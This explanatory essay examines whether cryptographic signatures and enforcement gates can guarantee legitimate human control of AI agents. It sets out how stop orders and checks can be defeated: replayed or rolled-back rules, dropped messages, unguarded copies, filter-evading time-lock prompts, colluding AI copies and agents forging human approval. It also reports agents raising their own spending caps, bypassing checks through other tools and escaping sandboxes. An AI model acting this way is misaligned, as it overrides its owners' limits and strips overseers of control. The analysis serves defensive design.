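# Whether cryptography can guarantee that an AI system is under legitimate human control

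## What a cryptographic guarantee of human control would have to prove

Cryptography is the study of mathematical methods for keeping messages secret and establishing who sent them. Electronic payments and software updates depend on the second use, because they carry marks that only the rightful sender should be able to make. In the last few years, researchers have proposed applying the same methods to AI systems, so that a human order to halt would take effect even if the system resisted.

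Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself by operating software, and the agent starts moving money that nobody asked it to move. An operator writes the order "stop agent 7", signs it digitally and sends it. A device between the agent and the bank's computers checks the signature and cuts the agent's connection. A device or program that checks a signature and then allows or blocks an action is called an *enforcement point*.

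Cryptography can verify one part of this sequence extremely well. The rest depends on cables, chips, where other copies of the agent are, and the law, and it is easy to assume wrongly that the signature guarantees those parts too.

### Why the check sits outside the model

Developers usually get an AI system to stop on request by training it to do so and repeating the rule in its instructions. The model itself processes the order, so its own computation determines whether it halts. Even if a model halts in every test, it may not halt in a case nobody tried. Leaving the decision to the model is riskiest when it has some reason to keep running.

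*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) argues that neither training in human values nor filters tuned by experience can guarantee that an AI beyond human ability stays controllable. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, reach the same conclusion and propose a gate with signed rules outside the AI. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go furthest, proposing hardware that checks signatures and mathematical proofs before it lets anything happen. They write that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

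The complaint about training is fair, but the alternative relies heavily on the word "provably", which has a narrower meaning in cryptography than in the rest of mathematics. To see how narrow, we need to look at what happens when the operator signs.

### Hashes, keys, nonces and roots of trust

A *hash function* turns a message of any length into a short, fixed-length string called its hash. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies, specifies that it should be infeasible to find an input that produces a hash chosen in advance, or to find two inputs with the same hash. "Stop agent 7" and "stop agent 8" therefore get different hashes, and the hash can stand in for the message.

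The operator also has a *key pair*, two mathematically linked values generated by a computer. The operator keeps the *private key* secret and can give the *public key* to anyone. To sign an order, the operator's device combines the private key with the order's hash to produce a *digital signature*. Only someone with the private key can make a valid signature for that order, and anyone with the public key can check it. The enforcement point hashes the order it received and uses the public key to check the signature against that hash. If someone changed the 7 to an 8 on the way, the check fails.

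Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, proposed this arrangement because of a weakness in the older one, where sender and receiver share a single secret and the receiver can forge the sender's messages. They wanted messages that anyone could check and that nobody else could have produced, the recipient included. This matters for AI control. An enforcement point needs only the public key, so an AI that broke into it would find nothing there with which to forge orders to other machines. (It might still switch the check off, which is a separate problem.)

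Digital signatures do not expire on their own. Suppose the operator stops the agent on Monday, signs "resume agent 7" on Tuesday and stops it again on Wednesday. If someone then resends a copy of Tuesday's message, the check passes because the signature is genuine. *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) gave the field its standard definition of forgery, which explicitly excludes reusing a genuine signature, so a proof of unforgeability does not rule out this attack.

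The remedy is a *nonce*, a value used once. The enforcement point sends a fresh number, and the operator signs the order together with that number, so the signed message can't be reused later. Diffie and Hellman knew the idea from military radar, which sends an approaching aircraft a changing challenge and checks the enciphered reply. They noted that the challenges can be predictable as long as they never repeat. They also suggested binding the date and time into the message.

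The guarantee would also have to prove whose public key it is. NIST points out that anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. The signature will still verify. One answer is a certificate, in which an authority signs a statement that the key belongs to this operator. But then someone has to vouch for the authority's own key. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) explains that this series ends at a trusted root, which people have to accept on grounds from outside the system. Hardware relies on a similar chain. A chip with a built-in key checks the first program that loads, that program checks the next, and so on up to the enforcement software. Designers assume that the component at the bottom, called the *root of trust*, is trustworthy, and every other check depends on it.

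### What a security proof says

A security proof shows that no attacker within a stated *threat model* can do X unless a named mathematical problem is easy to solve. The threat model lists what the designers assume an attacker can and cannot do.

Goldwasser and colleagues defined signature security against a strong attacker, who knows the public key and can ask the real signer to sign any messages, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. The attacker succeeds by producing a valid signature on any message the signer never signed, even a meaningless one. The definition counts only attacks whose running time grows no faster than some power of the key's length and whose chance of success shrinks no faster than one over some such power. This definition suits the stop order rather well, because an agent might see hundreds of genuine orders and could provoke some of them by its own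 behaviour.

Goldwasser and colleagues then proved that anyone with a method for forging signatures in their scheme could use it to split a large number into its two prime factors. So if factoring is infeasible, forging is too, but the proof does not show that factoring is infeasible. NIST does not expect the algorithms in its 2023 standard to withstand a large quantum computer. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

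Such a proof can mislead even when its premises are true. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes (2019) review their fifteen years of criticising such proofs. They divide a proof into a description of the protocol, a definition of the attacker, the assumptions, and the argument that connects them, and they have found failures in all four.

Bluetooth is the clearest example Koblitz and Menezes give of a security proof that missed a real attack. In 2009 Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof of security for the way two Bluetooth devices agree on a secret key. Nine years later Biham and Neumann presented an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations and gave the attacker the devices' key a quarter of the time. Roughly one Bluetooth product was then being shipped each year for every two people in the world. Koblitz and Menezes trace the failure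 to Lindell's having analysed a slightly simplified version of the protocol, which would have caught the attack.

Koblitz and Menezes would keep security proofs, which rule out whole classes of attack and help testers decide where else to look. But their criticism limits what follows from Tegmark and Omohundro's slogan that no intelligence can do what is provably impossible. The slogan is true, but the theorem applies only to a model of the machine, and the AI would be attacking the machine as built, which may differ from the model.

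### Attackers with limited and unlimited computing power

Diffie and Hellman called a system *computationally secure* if it is protected only by the amount of computation needed to break it, and *unconditionally secure* if no amount of computation would help an attacker. A signature with an ordinary public key can only be computationally secure, because verifying it requires no secret. An attacker with unlimited time could run the public check on every possible string until one passed.

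Chaum and Roijakkers (1991) make the same point in *Unconditionally-Secure Digital Signatures* about all the schemes known to them. Replacing factoring with an idealised hash function doesn't solve the problem. In *Lower Bounds on Signatures From Symmetric Primitives*, Barak and Mahmoody-Ghidary (2008) consider schemes of this type in which each key signs a single message. They prove that if the scheme's own procedures call the hash function q times in total, an attacker with unlimited computing power can break it with about 2^q calls.

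Numbers like that can be out of reach for real attackers. Wang and colleagues calculate that if each of eight billion people ran a 128-core processor, finding one 256-bit key by trial would take about 6 × 10^47 years. This figure applies only to trial and error. A better algorithm would skip most of the search, so Wang and colleagues have to assume that their imagined AI has no such algorithm. That is a large assumption, because they also grant the AI "infinite intelligence". One can estimate a limit on computing power from chips and electricity, but not a limit on ingenuity.

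Chaum and Roijakkers's scheme achieves unconditional security, but it requires a fixed group of people to prepare in advance. Each member sends the signer m pairs of secret random numbers, without revealing to the signer who sent which pairs. To sign a 0, the signer hands over the first number of every pair, and to sign a 1, the second. Each member then looks for their own numbers among them. A forger would have to guess numbers that were never public. A cheating signer doesn't know whose numbers are whose, and therefore can't tailor a signature to convince one member and fail with another. The chance of error is at most m × 0.65^m, which for m = 100 is about 2 in 10^17, however much computing power the cheat has.

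Chaum and Roijakkers' signature scheme is secure even against attackers with unlimited computing power. It could conceivably be used for stop orders, since a stop order is close to a one-bit message, and an operator, an enforcement point and a few auditors form a fixed group. However, the scheme has no public key that a stranger could use to check a signature, and it assumes a private channel between every two members and a broadcast channel that never fails. *Quantum Digital Signatures* describes another scheme that doesn't depend on limits to computing power, which keeps public keys but makes them out of quantum states. The AI-control proposals mostly use ordinary public-key signatures, which can at most guarantee security against attackers with bounded computing power.

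### Five claims inside one guarantee

Suppose, then, that the attacker is bounded and the signature scheme is sound. The operator wants to say that agent 7 is guaranteed to be under legitimate human control. For that to be true of the stop order, five things have to hold:

1. The order came from the key.
2. The order arrived.
3. The enforcement point obeyed it.
4. No other copy of the system escapes it.
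5. The key holder, the person or body able to sign with a key that the enforcement point accepts, had the right to give it.

A signature check proves only that a message was signed with a particular private key. In Goldwasser and colleagues' definition, verification is a function V(S, M, P) that takes a signature S, a message M and a public key P and returns true or false. If the message is a stop command, these inputs are the same whether or not the agent stops, whether one copy of it is running or a thousand, and whether the operator signed freely or at gunpoint, so the check can't distinguish between these cases.

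A guarantee of human control would have to prove that the human's orders arrive. Rescorla and Korver describe the threat model that internet engineers normally use, in which the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel and can read, alter, insert or remove messages without detection. Signatures protect against alteration and insertion, because an altered or invented order fails the check, but not against removal, which leaves no message to check. If an attacker removes a stop order, the enforcement point receives nothing, just as it would if the operator were content to let the agent run. Designers can reverse the default, as in proposals for chips that halt unless they keep receiving fresh signed licences, so that an attacker who cuts the line stops the agent.

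**Obedience.** The same threat model assumes that nobody has compromised the machines at either end. Rescorla and Korver write that protection without that assumption is "extraordinarily difficult". The assumption is sensible for email, but it leaves out the hard part of AI control, because the AI may run on the receiving machine or be able to reach it. Arkko, in a later memo on internet threat models, asks designers to consider endpoints that are malicious or whose interests do not align with those of their users. An AI agent that resists control fits that description closely. An enforcement point could verify the stop order correctly and then, through a bug or tampering, leave the connection open. NIST cautions that using a product that conforms to its standard does not guarantee the security of the overall system.

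**Copies.** The fourth claim is that every computer capable of running the agent has an enforcement point. If someone, or the agent itself, has copied the model's files to a server without one, that server never checks for a signature and the stop order has no effect there. Keys can't rule this out, because the claim is about the world's hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this consequence and call for a global industry standard under which powerful chips and operating systems run only code that carries a proof of compliance.

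The guarantee would have to prove that whoever signs a command has the right to give it. A valid signature "does not imply authorization", Rescorla and Korver warn. A company's server may trust certificates from both the accounting and computing departments but need to give them different privileges. A list of the commands each key may authorise solves that problem, but it doesn't help when the wrong person has the key. NIST defines the owner of a key pair as the entity authorised to use it, yet a thief's signature made with that key verifies exactly as the owner's does.

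The list also doesn't help when an authorized person signs something they didn't mean to approve. Rescorla and Korver describe a signer whose key is safe on a smartcard while the other party controls the screen, so the signer can approve one message believing it to be another. An AI agent that writes the summaries its operator reads before signing would have the same kind of control. *Legitimate control* means control by people who are entitled to exercise it, act within their authority, and are neither coerced nor deceived. An enforcement point that holds a public key and a list of permissions cannot determine whether any of these conditions is met.

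## Signed orders checked by a gate outside the AI system

Governable AI, a design Wang and colleagues published in August 2025, gives the AI no direct connection to the machinery it controls. In their example of a self-driving car, the AI runs on one device, and a second device, the controller, connects to the steering, motor and brakes. When the AI sends a command, a program on the controller called the rule enforcement module checks it against a set of signed rules and passes on either the command or a safer substitute. One rule might limit the steering angle according to the car's speed, so a command for a sharp turn at motorway speed would reach the wheels as a gentle one.

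The rule module is deliberately simple. Its rules exclude recursion and probabilities, and its decision logic computes an answer from the command, the rules and the car's current state without changing anything else. Because the possible inputs are discrete and bounded, engineers can test the logic exhaustively or verify it with formal tools. A traffic authority or other official body writes the rules in something close to ordinary language, and an interpreter inside the module translates them.

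One private key signs the rule module and another signs the rules. Each key has its own signing terminal outside the car. The terminals stay offline and switched off when nobody is signing.

### A stop order written as a rule

To stop the AI under this design, the operator signs a rule that turns every command into "no operation". Wang and colleagues write *rectify(c, r, s)* for the command that comes out when the AI sends command *c* under rules *r* in state *s*. For a stop rule, *rectify(c, r, s) = NOP* for every *c* and every *s*. The rule then goes through ten steps:

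1. The signer plugs a USB key into the offline terminal. A chip in the USB key holds the private key.
2. The signer starts the signing program and gives it the rule.
3. The program computes the rule's hash.
4. It sends the hash to the chip.
5. The chip signs the hash, and the private key never leaves the chip.
6. The program collects the signature.
7. Someone copies the rule and the signature to the controller.
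8. The rule module computes the hash of the rule it received.
9. It applies the public key to the signature.
10. If the result matches the hash, it loads the rule.

An attacker who blocks the file in step 7 leaves the old rules in force.

"No operation" (NOP) is also a poor stop order for a car. In the prototype, the rule module sends nothing to the actuators when the result is NOP. That is right for an agent moving money, but a car at 100 km/h would keep rolling. The car's stop rule would have to command braking instead, which the design permits.

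Signing a stop order is also slow, because the operator must fetch a USB key and start an offline terminal. Wang and colleagues reject human intervention as a safeguard partly because people need at least 100 milliseconds to begin a physical action, while a processor core executes billions of instructions a second. Signing takes far longer than 100 milliseconds. A quicker design would add a standing rule that replaces every command with a stop when a switch is on, so the operator could stop the car without signing anything new.

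### Loading an old rule again

The ten steps include no nonce or date, so they don't stop anyone from reusing an old signed order. For example, the authority might sign ordinary driving rules in January and a stop rule in March. If someone then copies the January file back onto the controller, the file passes steps 8 to 10 and the AI starts driving again.

The Update Framework, a specification for delivering signed software updates, calls this problem a rollback attack. It requires that nobody be able to trick a client into installing software older than a version the client had already found to be available.

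Wang and colleagues describe a defence in a later passage on implementation, though not in the ten steps. The rule module checks a version number as well as the signature before it applies an update. They don't explain how. The number has to be part of the signed data, or an attacker could write a new number on an old file. The controller also has to store the highest number it has accepted, in storage that survives a restart and that the attacker can't reset. A nonce would make this stored number unnecessary, but the signer would have to answer a fresh challenge from the car for each update, which is awkward with a terminal that is normally switched off.

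Version checks can fail without anyone noticing. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a flaw in go-tuf, a program that implements the specification. For every kind of file except root files, go-tuf compared the new version number with zero instead of the last trusted number, so the check always passed. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.3.0.

A version number can also be too high. The Update Framework guards against "fast-forward" attacks, in which a file with an enormous version number makes every later file look out of date. If a gate accepted one validly signed rule with the maximum version number, whether because of a stolen key or a typing error, it would reject every later stop order.

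### The premises of the proof

Wang and colleagues offer a formal proof that, whatever the AI sends, the actuators receive only acceptable commands. It rests on these premises:

| Premise | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| H1 | The AI and the critical system run on physically separate devices. |
| H2 | The AI attacks only through software and networks, never physically. |
| H3 | People can write rules under which every corrected command is acceptable. |
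| CT1 | Each public key matches exactly one private key. |
| CT2 | Verification gives back the signed data if the keys match, and only then. |
| CT3 | Two different inputs never have the same hash. |
| L1, L2 | The rule module and the signing program do exactly what their specifications require. |
| L3, L4 | The module and the rules that load have passed a check against the signatures on the approved versions. |

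H1 would fail for an AI that administers the computers it runs on. H2 rules out a robot that solders the actuators' circuits to the AI's output, an example Wang and colleagues give. It also rules out a person who does the soldering because the AI paid or deceived them.

H3 is easy to satisfy if some command is safe in every state, because a rule can always substitute that command, but a car under such a rule would never go anywhere useful. Rules that let it drive need information about what is on the road. Wang and colleagues give "slow down or brake when encountering obstacles" as a clear rule that officials could formalise, but applying it requires something that can detect obstacles in camera images. A decision tree that compares a few numbers can't recognise a child in a photograph. If a neural network does the recognising, the gate depends on a component that nobody has verified, and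 if the AI does it, the AI controls the gate's input. Wang and colleagues treat the adequacy of the rules as outside their subject, which is reasonable for a proof, but much of the difficulty of driving safely lies in making the rules adequate.

L1 and L2 assume bug-free software, which may be achievable for a tiny rule module. But the prototype also depends on Linux, and the proof has no premise about Linux. Wang and colleagues rely on checking the operating system at startup, which doesn't rule out an attack that exploits a flaw while the system is running.

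The weakest premise is L4, which covers the loading of rules:

*verify(sign(hash(qr), prv), pub) = hash(r)*

Here *qr* is the good rule from H3 and *r* is the rule that the module actually loads. The formula assumes that the signature being checked is on the good rule, and the proof concludes from this that *r = qr*. The January rules have their own genuine signature and would pass the real check, but the formula excludes them. So the proof assumes that old rules never return and doesn't show that the design stops them.

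The proof also doesn't rule out forgery, which the standard definition of signature security was written to cover. Under CT2, a signature made with the wrong key never verifies as the data that was signed, but the premises allow it to verify as the hash of some *other* rule. The proof's first derived step, that the keys match and the rule is unchanged whenever a check succeeds, therefore doesn't follow. CT2 is also a strange description of Ed25519 and ECDSA, two of the three signature algorithms that Wang and colleagues recommend, because verification in those schemes returns yes or no and doesn't reproduce any data.

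Both faults look fixable. Unforgeability could replace CT2, and L4 could require the newest rule the authority has signed. The fixed theorem would hold only against attackers with limited computing power.

### What "infinite intelligence" can mean

Wang and colleagues want more than that. They use "infinite intelligence" to mean that the AI knows the whole design and all the source code, finds every vulnerability and computes the best possible attack.

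CT3 can't be true against such an opponent, because it isn't true of any hash function with a fixed output length. A 256-bit hash has 2^256 possible values, but there are 2^257 files that are 257 bits long, so some of them must share a hash. Wang and colleagues mention that a collision has a negligible probability, but their formal premise makes no exception for it. Cryptographers believe instead that nobody with realistic computing power can *find* a collision. A generic search for one in a 256-bit hash takes about 2^128 attempts. An AI that helps to draft the rules could use a collision to offer a harmless file for signature and later swap in a harmful file with the same hash.

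Their assumption that the AI has no better method than exhaustive search is already false for public-key signatures. Breaking RSA means factoring a large number, and known methods do this far faster than trying every key. For a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, the kind Ed25519 uses, known methods need about 2^128 steps instead of 2^256. Their hypothetical worldwide fleet of processors, at one step per clock cycle, would need between three and four billion years instead of 6 × 10^47. That is still too long for a practical attack, but better mathematics alone has cut the estimate by a factor of about 10^38.

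An attacker who has read the whole design still can't forge a signature on a rule, as long as the attacker has limited computing power, no forging algorithm is much faster than the known ones, and the software has no exploitable flaws.

### The prototype tests

Wang and colleagues tested the rule module with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, as the driver. The model had to plan a route across a grid of passable and impassable squares. For each of three grid sizes, they drew ten random maps and tested them ten times. Alone, the model succeeded in 90% of tests on 3×3 grids, 70% on 5×5 and 10% on 7×7. With the rule module, it succeeded in every test. Whenever the model proposed a move off the passable squares, the module returned the violation as feedback, and the model tried again until its next step was legal.

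This is good evidence that a gate that allows retries corrects a planner's unintentional mistakes. But the model wasn't trying to get past the gate, and the gate had perfect map data, which no car has.

Their security tests were demonstrations. Linux blocked an altered rule module from running, an altered rule file from being opened, and an unauthorised process from opening the actuator port. They report no test with an old rule file that still had its genuine signature.

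### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

Some commercial agent controls run inside the agent's own process and work only if the agent's software calls them. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, mention a production agent that got round such a check by taking the same action through a different tool. They set four requirements for a control that deserves the name:

1. It runs as a separate process, and the agent can't write to its code, settings or stored data.
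2. It sits on the only path between the agent and any consequential action.
3. It is *fail-closed*, meaning that a missing or failed check blocks the action. The agent doesn't start at all without it.
4. Every allowed action leaves a signed record that outsiders can check, using a key that the control process doesn't hold.

Dobrin and Chmiel's separate process is less isolated than the separate device in Governable AI, and they assume that the host computer is trustworthy. Their design handles time better, because each authorisation includes a nonce and an expiry time, and the kernel refuses duplicates while the authorisation is valid. Under Governable AI the car drives until a stop rule arrives, whereas Dobrin and Chmiel require a new authorisation for every action, so a broken connection stops the agent.

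Dobrin and Chmiel checked the fail-closed property by computer in two ways. They used a theorem prover to confirm, for a simplified model of the gate, that the gate passes an action only if the kernel returned "allow" and the connection had no error. They also used a tool called Kani to verify a circuit-breaker function in the shipped code. After repeated failures, the breaker opens and refuses every request until a waiting period has passed, then lets a single trial request through. The function's inputs are the breaker's state (closed, open or half-open), whether the waiting period is over, and whether a trial request is already under way. These give 12 possible cases, and Kani confirmed that the function refuses in every case where it should.

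The production code calls this function directly, so the proof avoids the flaw in the Bluetooth proof, which covered a simplified version of the real protocol. But twelve cases are few enough to test one by one, and Dobrin and Chmiel include a test that does so. Signature checking, the log and policy evaluation have tests but no proof. The developers' experience suggests that these parts are harder to get right. When they moved the kernel from Python to Rust, the two versions gave identical output on 1,000 test requests. After deployment, the first full daily comparison found nine differences that an earlier sampled check had missed, and some affected the decisions.

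For the main trial, Dobrin and Chmiel attached the kernel to an exact replica of a production system that rewrites parts of its own software, and built an adversary that tried to escape. The adversary could forge and replay operator tokens and make its own signing keys, but was assumed to be unable to read the operator's key. In 1,000 attempted self-modifications, the kernel refused all 704 that targeted the protected core and allowed the 296 harmless ones. The operator then issued a stop order by setting the permitted level of autonomy to zero, and the kernel refused all of the next 300 changes, including 91 harmless ones, as intended. A separate campaign of 6,240 authorisation round trips, 6,038 of them through the finished Rust kernel, produced no bypass.

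The test subject was a deterministic world model, a program that predicts how its environment will change, not a frontier language model. The developers chose the types of attack, so the 704 attempts were not a random sample of what a capable attacker would try. If they had been, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. The trial shows that the kernel applies its rule consistently to attacks its developers had thought of, and Dobrin and Chmiel call it evidence of robustness, not a proof of completeness. They have not yet commissioned an outside team to attack a live deployment.

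### Why filters that judge text can fail

The rule module compares a steering angle with a number, and the kernel compares a requested change with a list of protected components. Many safeguards in use today have the harder task of classifying a language model's prompts or outputs as harmful or harmless.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such filters have a limit that more training can't remove. The proof uses *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to make and slow to solve. In the classic version, the solver must square a number *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, a product of two large primes. As far as anyone knows, extra machines don't speed this up. The puzzle's maker has a shortcut because they know the two primes.

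A time-lock puzzle can hide a harmful request inside text that looks like an ordinary prompt. A model that can run for *t* steps can unlock the request, but a filter that must answer much sooner can't detect that anything is hidden. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Under that assumption, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can distinguish the two sources.

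The model in the theorem is artificial, built to look for puzzles and follow the instructions it finds in them, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular deployed model has this weakness. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) respond to this objection in the ICLR version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, arguing that a filter supplied from outside has to work whatever is inside the model. That is a reasonable answer for a regulator who can't inspect the model. The theorem also leaves open whether a filter with as much computing power as the model could work, though such a filter would be expensive and someone would have to make sure it was safe too.

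The result for output filters is stronger in one way, because it covers even filters that run for longer than the model. But it applies only when the harm becomes apparent later, to a user or environment that spends more computation on the text than the filter did. Ball and colleagues note that a filter is trivial to build if the harm is easy to recognise in the text itself.

The 2025 version adds a theorem that matters for AI systems that might cooperate against their operators. If the model and the sender share a secret key, Ball and colleagues need only a weaker assumption, that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse). The result then covers every filter that runs in polynomial time. Two copies of one agent that exchange messages through a text filter could share such a key from the start.

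For the final version of their paper, Ball and colleagues also ran 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, written to get past a model's safeguards, through two small filters. Llama Guard 2 let 34% through and ShieldGemma 79%. When they disguised the prompts so that reading them took extra computation, Llama Guard 2 let through between 66% and 88%, depending on the disguise. ShieldGemma's rate was already high and reached at most 92%.

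### Gates that check a few discrete commands

The filtering theorem applies only when a harmful message can hide among a very large number of innocent ones, as it can in free text. If a gate accepts only eight driving commands, the AI can convey at most three bits per command. More importantly, "turn left ten degrees" has the same effect on the wheels whatever the AI meant by it, so the gate doesn't need to decode a hidden meaning. It can check which of the eight commands are acceptable in the current state. A long series of permitted commands could still spell out a message to someone watching the car, but it couldn't make the brakes do anything the rules forbid.

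*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that a deterministic gate can enforce a policy exactly if every violation happens at an identifiable step and the gate can recognise that step before it occurs. Its example is an assistant that sends email and makes payments under three policies. The assistant must never email personal information to anyone outside an approved list, never pay a recipient more than a set amount per day, and never send anything after the user revokes its access. The payment cap qualifies, and so does the rule about revocation, which is a stop order. The cap needs a running total, which the stateless logic in Governable AI would have to receive as part of the car's or account's state. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" doesn't qualify, because no single step breaks it.

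The rule about personal information needs a fallible judge to read the email. Ray had 23 AI judges score 132 short instructions, some legitimate and some malicious, then set each judge's threshold to miss at most 5% of violations. For every judge, the threshold that met this target blocked everything. With a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions. In live runs, one judge cut successful attacks on an agent from 45 in 949 episodes to 4, while blocking 78% of the agent's calls. The judges were also easy to mislead. Adding a single fixed 16-token phrase to what they read raised the miss rates of 8 out of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

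Agents that write and run code are a harder case than the email assistant. A program's text is finite and exact, but there is no limit to what the program may do. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a program that searches for a solution to a puzzle and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and no procedure can determine whether a solution exists for every puzzle. A gate can therefore catch any violation by running the program and waiting, but it can't identify every safe program in advance.

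Ordinary programs rarely cause this problem. Of 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that 1.6% were unsafe, and a trial run of 128 steps caught all of them. Seven of the eight gates he tried failed every time against programs written specifically to defeat them. The eighth succeeded by running each program for the full time allowed.

For H3, this means the authority can't write rules that admit every safe program and refuse every unsafe one. It can write a conservative list of recognisable forms, but this would refuse a lot of harmless work. Among Pérez-Acle's test systems, a simple list of this kind admitted 72% of the safe ones with three states, the smallest size tested, and 47% of the safe ones with five. The other option is to let the program run and have the gate intercept each forbidden action as the program attempts it, so the gate again checks only single commands.

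## Proof that a human approved an action

A gate can decide many commands by rule, but others need judgement. A 400-dollar payment to a supplier may be routine or fraudulent, and a gate that checks only the amount and the recipient can't determine which. Designers therefore often make the gate wait for a person's approval, an arrangement called *human in the loop*. This works only if the gate can distinguish the person's approval from one the agent produced.

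Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, worked out when a gate can prove that a human approved an action. They call human approval *inalienable* if the agent can't supply it in the person's place, even after taking over the person's computer. They also tested a widely used kind of approval that lacks this property.

### Ten models and a spending cap

The payments company Circle offers cryptocurrency wallets that an AI agent can operate for its owner. The owner can set a spending cap, and Circle rejects any payment above it. To change the cap, someone has to enter a one-time code that Circle emails to the owner.

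Breckenridge and colleagues gave an agent a wallet holding 10 USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, with a spending cap of 0.01 USDC a day. The agent could also browse the web and read its owner's email, as many personal agents can. They ran it with ten models, 20 times per model in each of three conditions. In the condition without an attacker, the agent had to pay three invoices of 0.01 USDC each, but the cap kept it from paying them all in one day. The researchers instructed it to stop and ask if a request conflicted with the user's constraints, but didn't mention the cap in its instructions.

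Nine of the ten models raised their own spending cap at least once. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, paid up to the limit and reported the remaining invoices to the user. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 raised the daily cap from 0.01 to 5 USDC to pay invoices worth 0.03, and mentioned the change in its final report.

A single violation in 20 runs was enough to count a model, and the rates differed a lot between models, with no clear relation to capability. The prompt also told the agent that it was running without human supervision, which may have encouraged it to solve the problem alone. Opus 5.5's 20 runs without a violation don't show that it is safe, because a model that raised the cap in 14% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of that result. An owner could see an agent respect the cap for weeks and then lose that protection by switching models or through one unlucky run.

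In the other two conditions, an attacker could email the owner. In one, the attacker urged the paying agent to raise the cap, and seven models did so. This was fewer than without the attacker, because some models flagged the email as suspicious and deferred to the user. In the other, the agent's only task was to summarise the inbox, but five models raised the cap and paid the attacker.

Breckenridge and colleagues reported their results to Circle in September 2026. Circle now warns owners never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email account. The advice is sensible, but the cap then holds only if every owner follows it and the agent finds no other way into the inbox.

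### The parties and the channels between them

To find out what would work better, Breckenridge and colleagues built a formal model with up to four parties:

- The *human* (H) decides whether to approve an action.
- The *platform* (P) is the computer on which the agent runs. The agent controls it completely.
- The *service* (S), such as a bank or wallet provider, carries out the action once it has proof of approval. It is the enforcement point, and the model assumes it is honest.
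- The *trusted entity* (T) is a device or party outside the agent's control that can keep a secret key. It could be a small device in the owner's pocket or a counter at a bank branch.

Every message between the human and the service passes through the platform or, if there is one, the trusted entity. Breckenridge and colleagues took this model from *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015), a study of online banking and voting on compromised computers.

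Each channel has a direction and one of four labels:

| Label | Can the attacker read messages? | Can the attacker insert its own messages? |
|---|---|---|
| ins (insecure) | yes | yes |
| auth (authentic) | yes | no |
| conf (confidential) | no | yes |
| sec (secure) | no | no |

The attacker can delay or discard messages on all four. Discarding a stop order helps the agent, but discarding an approval only blocks the agent's own action.

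It is a strong assumption that an agent completely controls the platform. Breckenridge and colleagues accept that sandboxes and restricted permissions often do contain an agent, but they consider them a weak foundation because early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic AI model, repeatedly got past restrictions on their access. An owner who is confident in the sandbox could use weaker safeguards than Breckenridge and colleagues' model requires. That confidence is harder to justify for agents that can find unknown flaws in operating systems.

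### Completeness and approval-binding

An approval protocol has three parts. In *Enroll*, the service obtains a verification key *vk*. In *Approve(m)*, the parties handle a request for an action *m*, and the service ends up with either a proof *π* or nothing. *Verify(vk, m, π)* returns 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise.

Breckenridge and colleagues require two properties:

- *Completeness*: if all parties follow the protocol, nobody interferes and the human approves *m*, the service obtains a proof for which *Verify(vk, m, π) = 1*.
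- *Approval-binding*: if the attacker can produce any *m* and *π* for which *Verify(vk, m, π) = 1*, then the human received a request for *m* and approved it.

Neither is worth much alone. A gate that refuses everything is approval-binding, and a gate that accepts everything is complete.

The definition deliberately leaves out how the human reaches a decision. When a request for *m* arrives, the human receives the decision as a bit *b_m* from outside the model. If the bit is 1, the human sends the reply the protocol prescribes. Otherwise, the human sends nothing.

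The model does not cover replay. To require a fresh approval each time someone repeats a payment, the service has to include a nonce in *m*.

### Why a protocol fails without a trusted entity

Theorem 4 covers the case with only a human, a platform and a service. It states that if a protocol is complete, it isn't approval-binding. To prove this, Breckenridge and colleagues let the agent imitate the human:

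1. The agent runs a copy of the human's part of the protocol on the platform. The human starts with no secret, so the copy can do everything the human can.
2. During enrolment, the agent delivers every message meant for the human to the copy instead.
3. The agent requests action *m* and gives the copy a decision bit of 1.
4. The service now receives exactly the messages that it would have received if a real person had approved *m*. By completeness, it accepts them.
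5. The real person never received a request, so the service holds a valid proof for an action that nobody approved.

Better software on the platform can't fix this, because the argument applies to any protocol. It would apply even to a person who could do cryptography in their head. The copy lacks only the real human's decision, which the agent can supply.

Many agent programs have approval prompts that run on the same machine as the agent. Breckenridge and colleagues give LangGraph, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as examples. Such a prompt can restrain an agent that stays within its permissions, but it can't prove to a bank that a human approved an action if the bank suspects the agent has taken over the machine.

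Once the owner types a secret such as a password into the platform, the agent can read it and use it again. But Basin and colleagues prove that a secret works if it is used only once. Suppose a person and a server have agreed beforehand that a random value *x* stands for the message *y*. The person can then type *x* into a compromised computer, and the computer can neither learn *y* nor replace it with another message.

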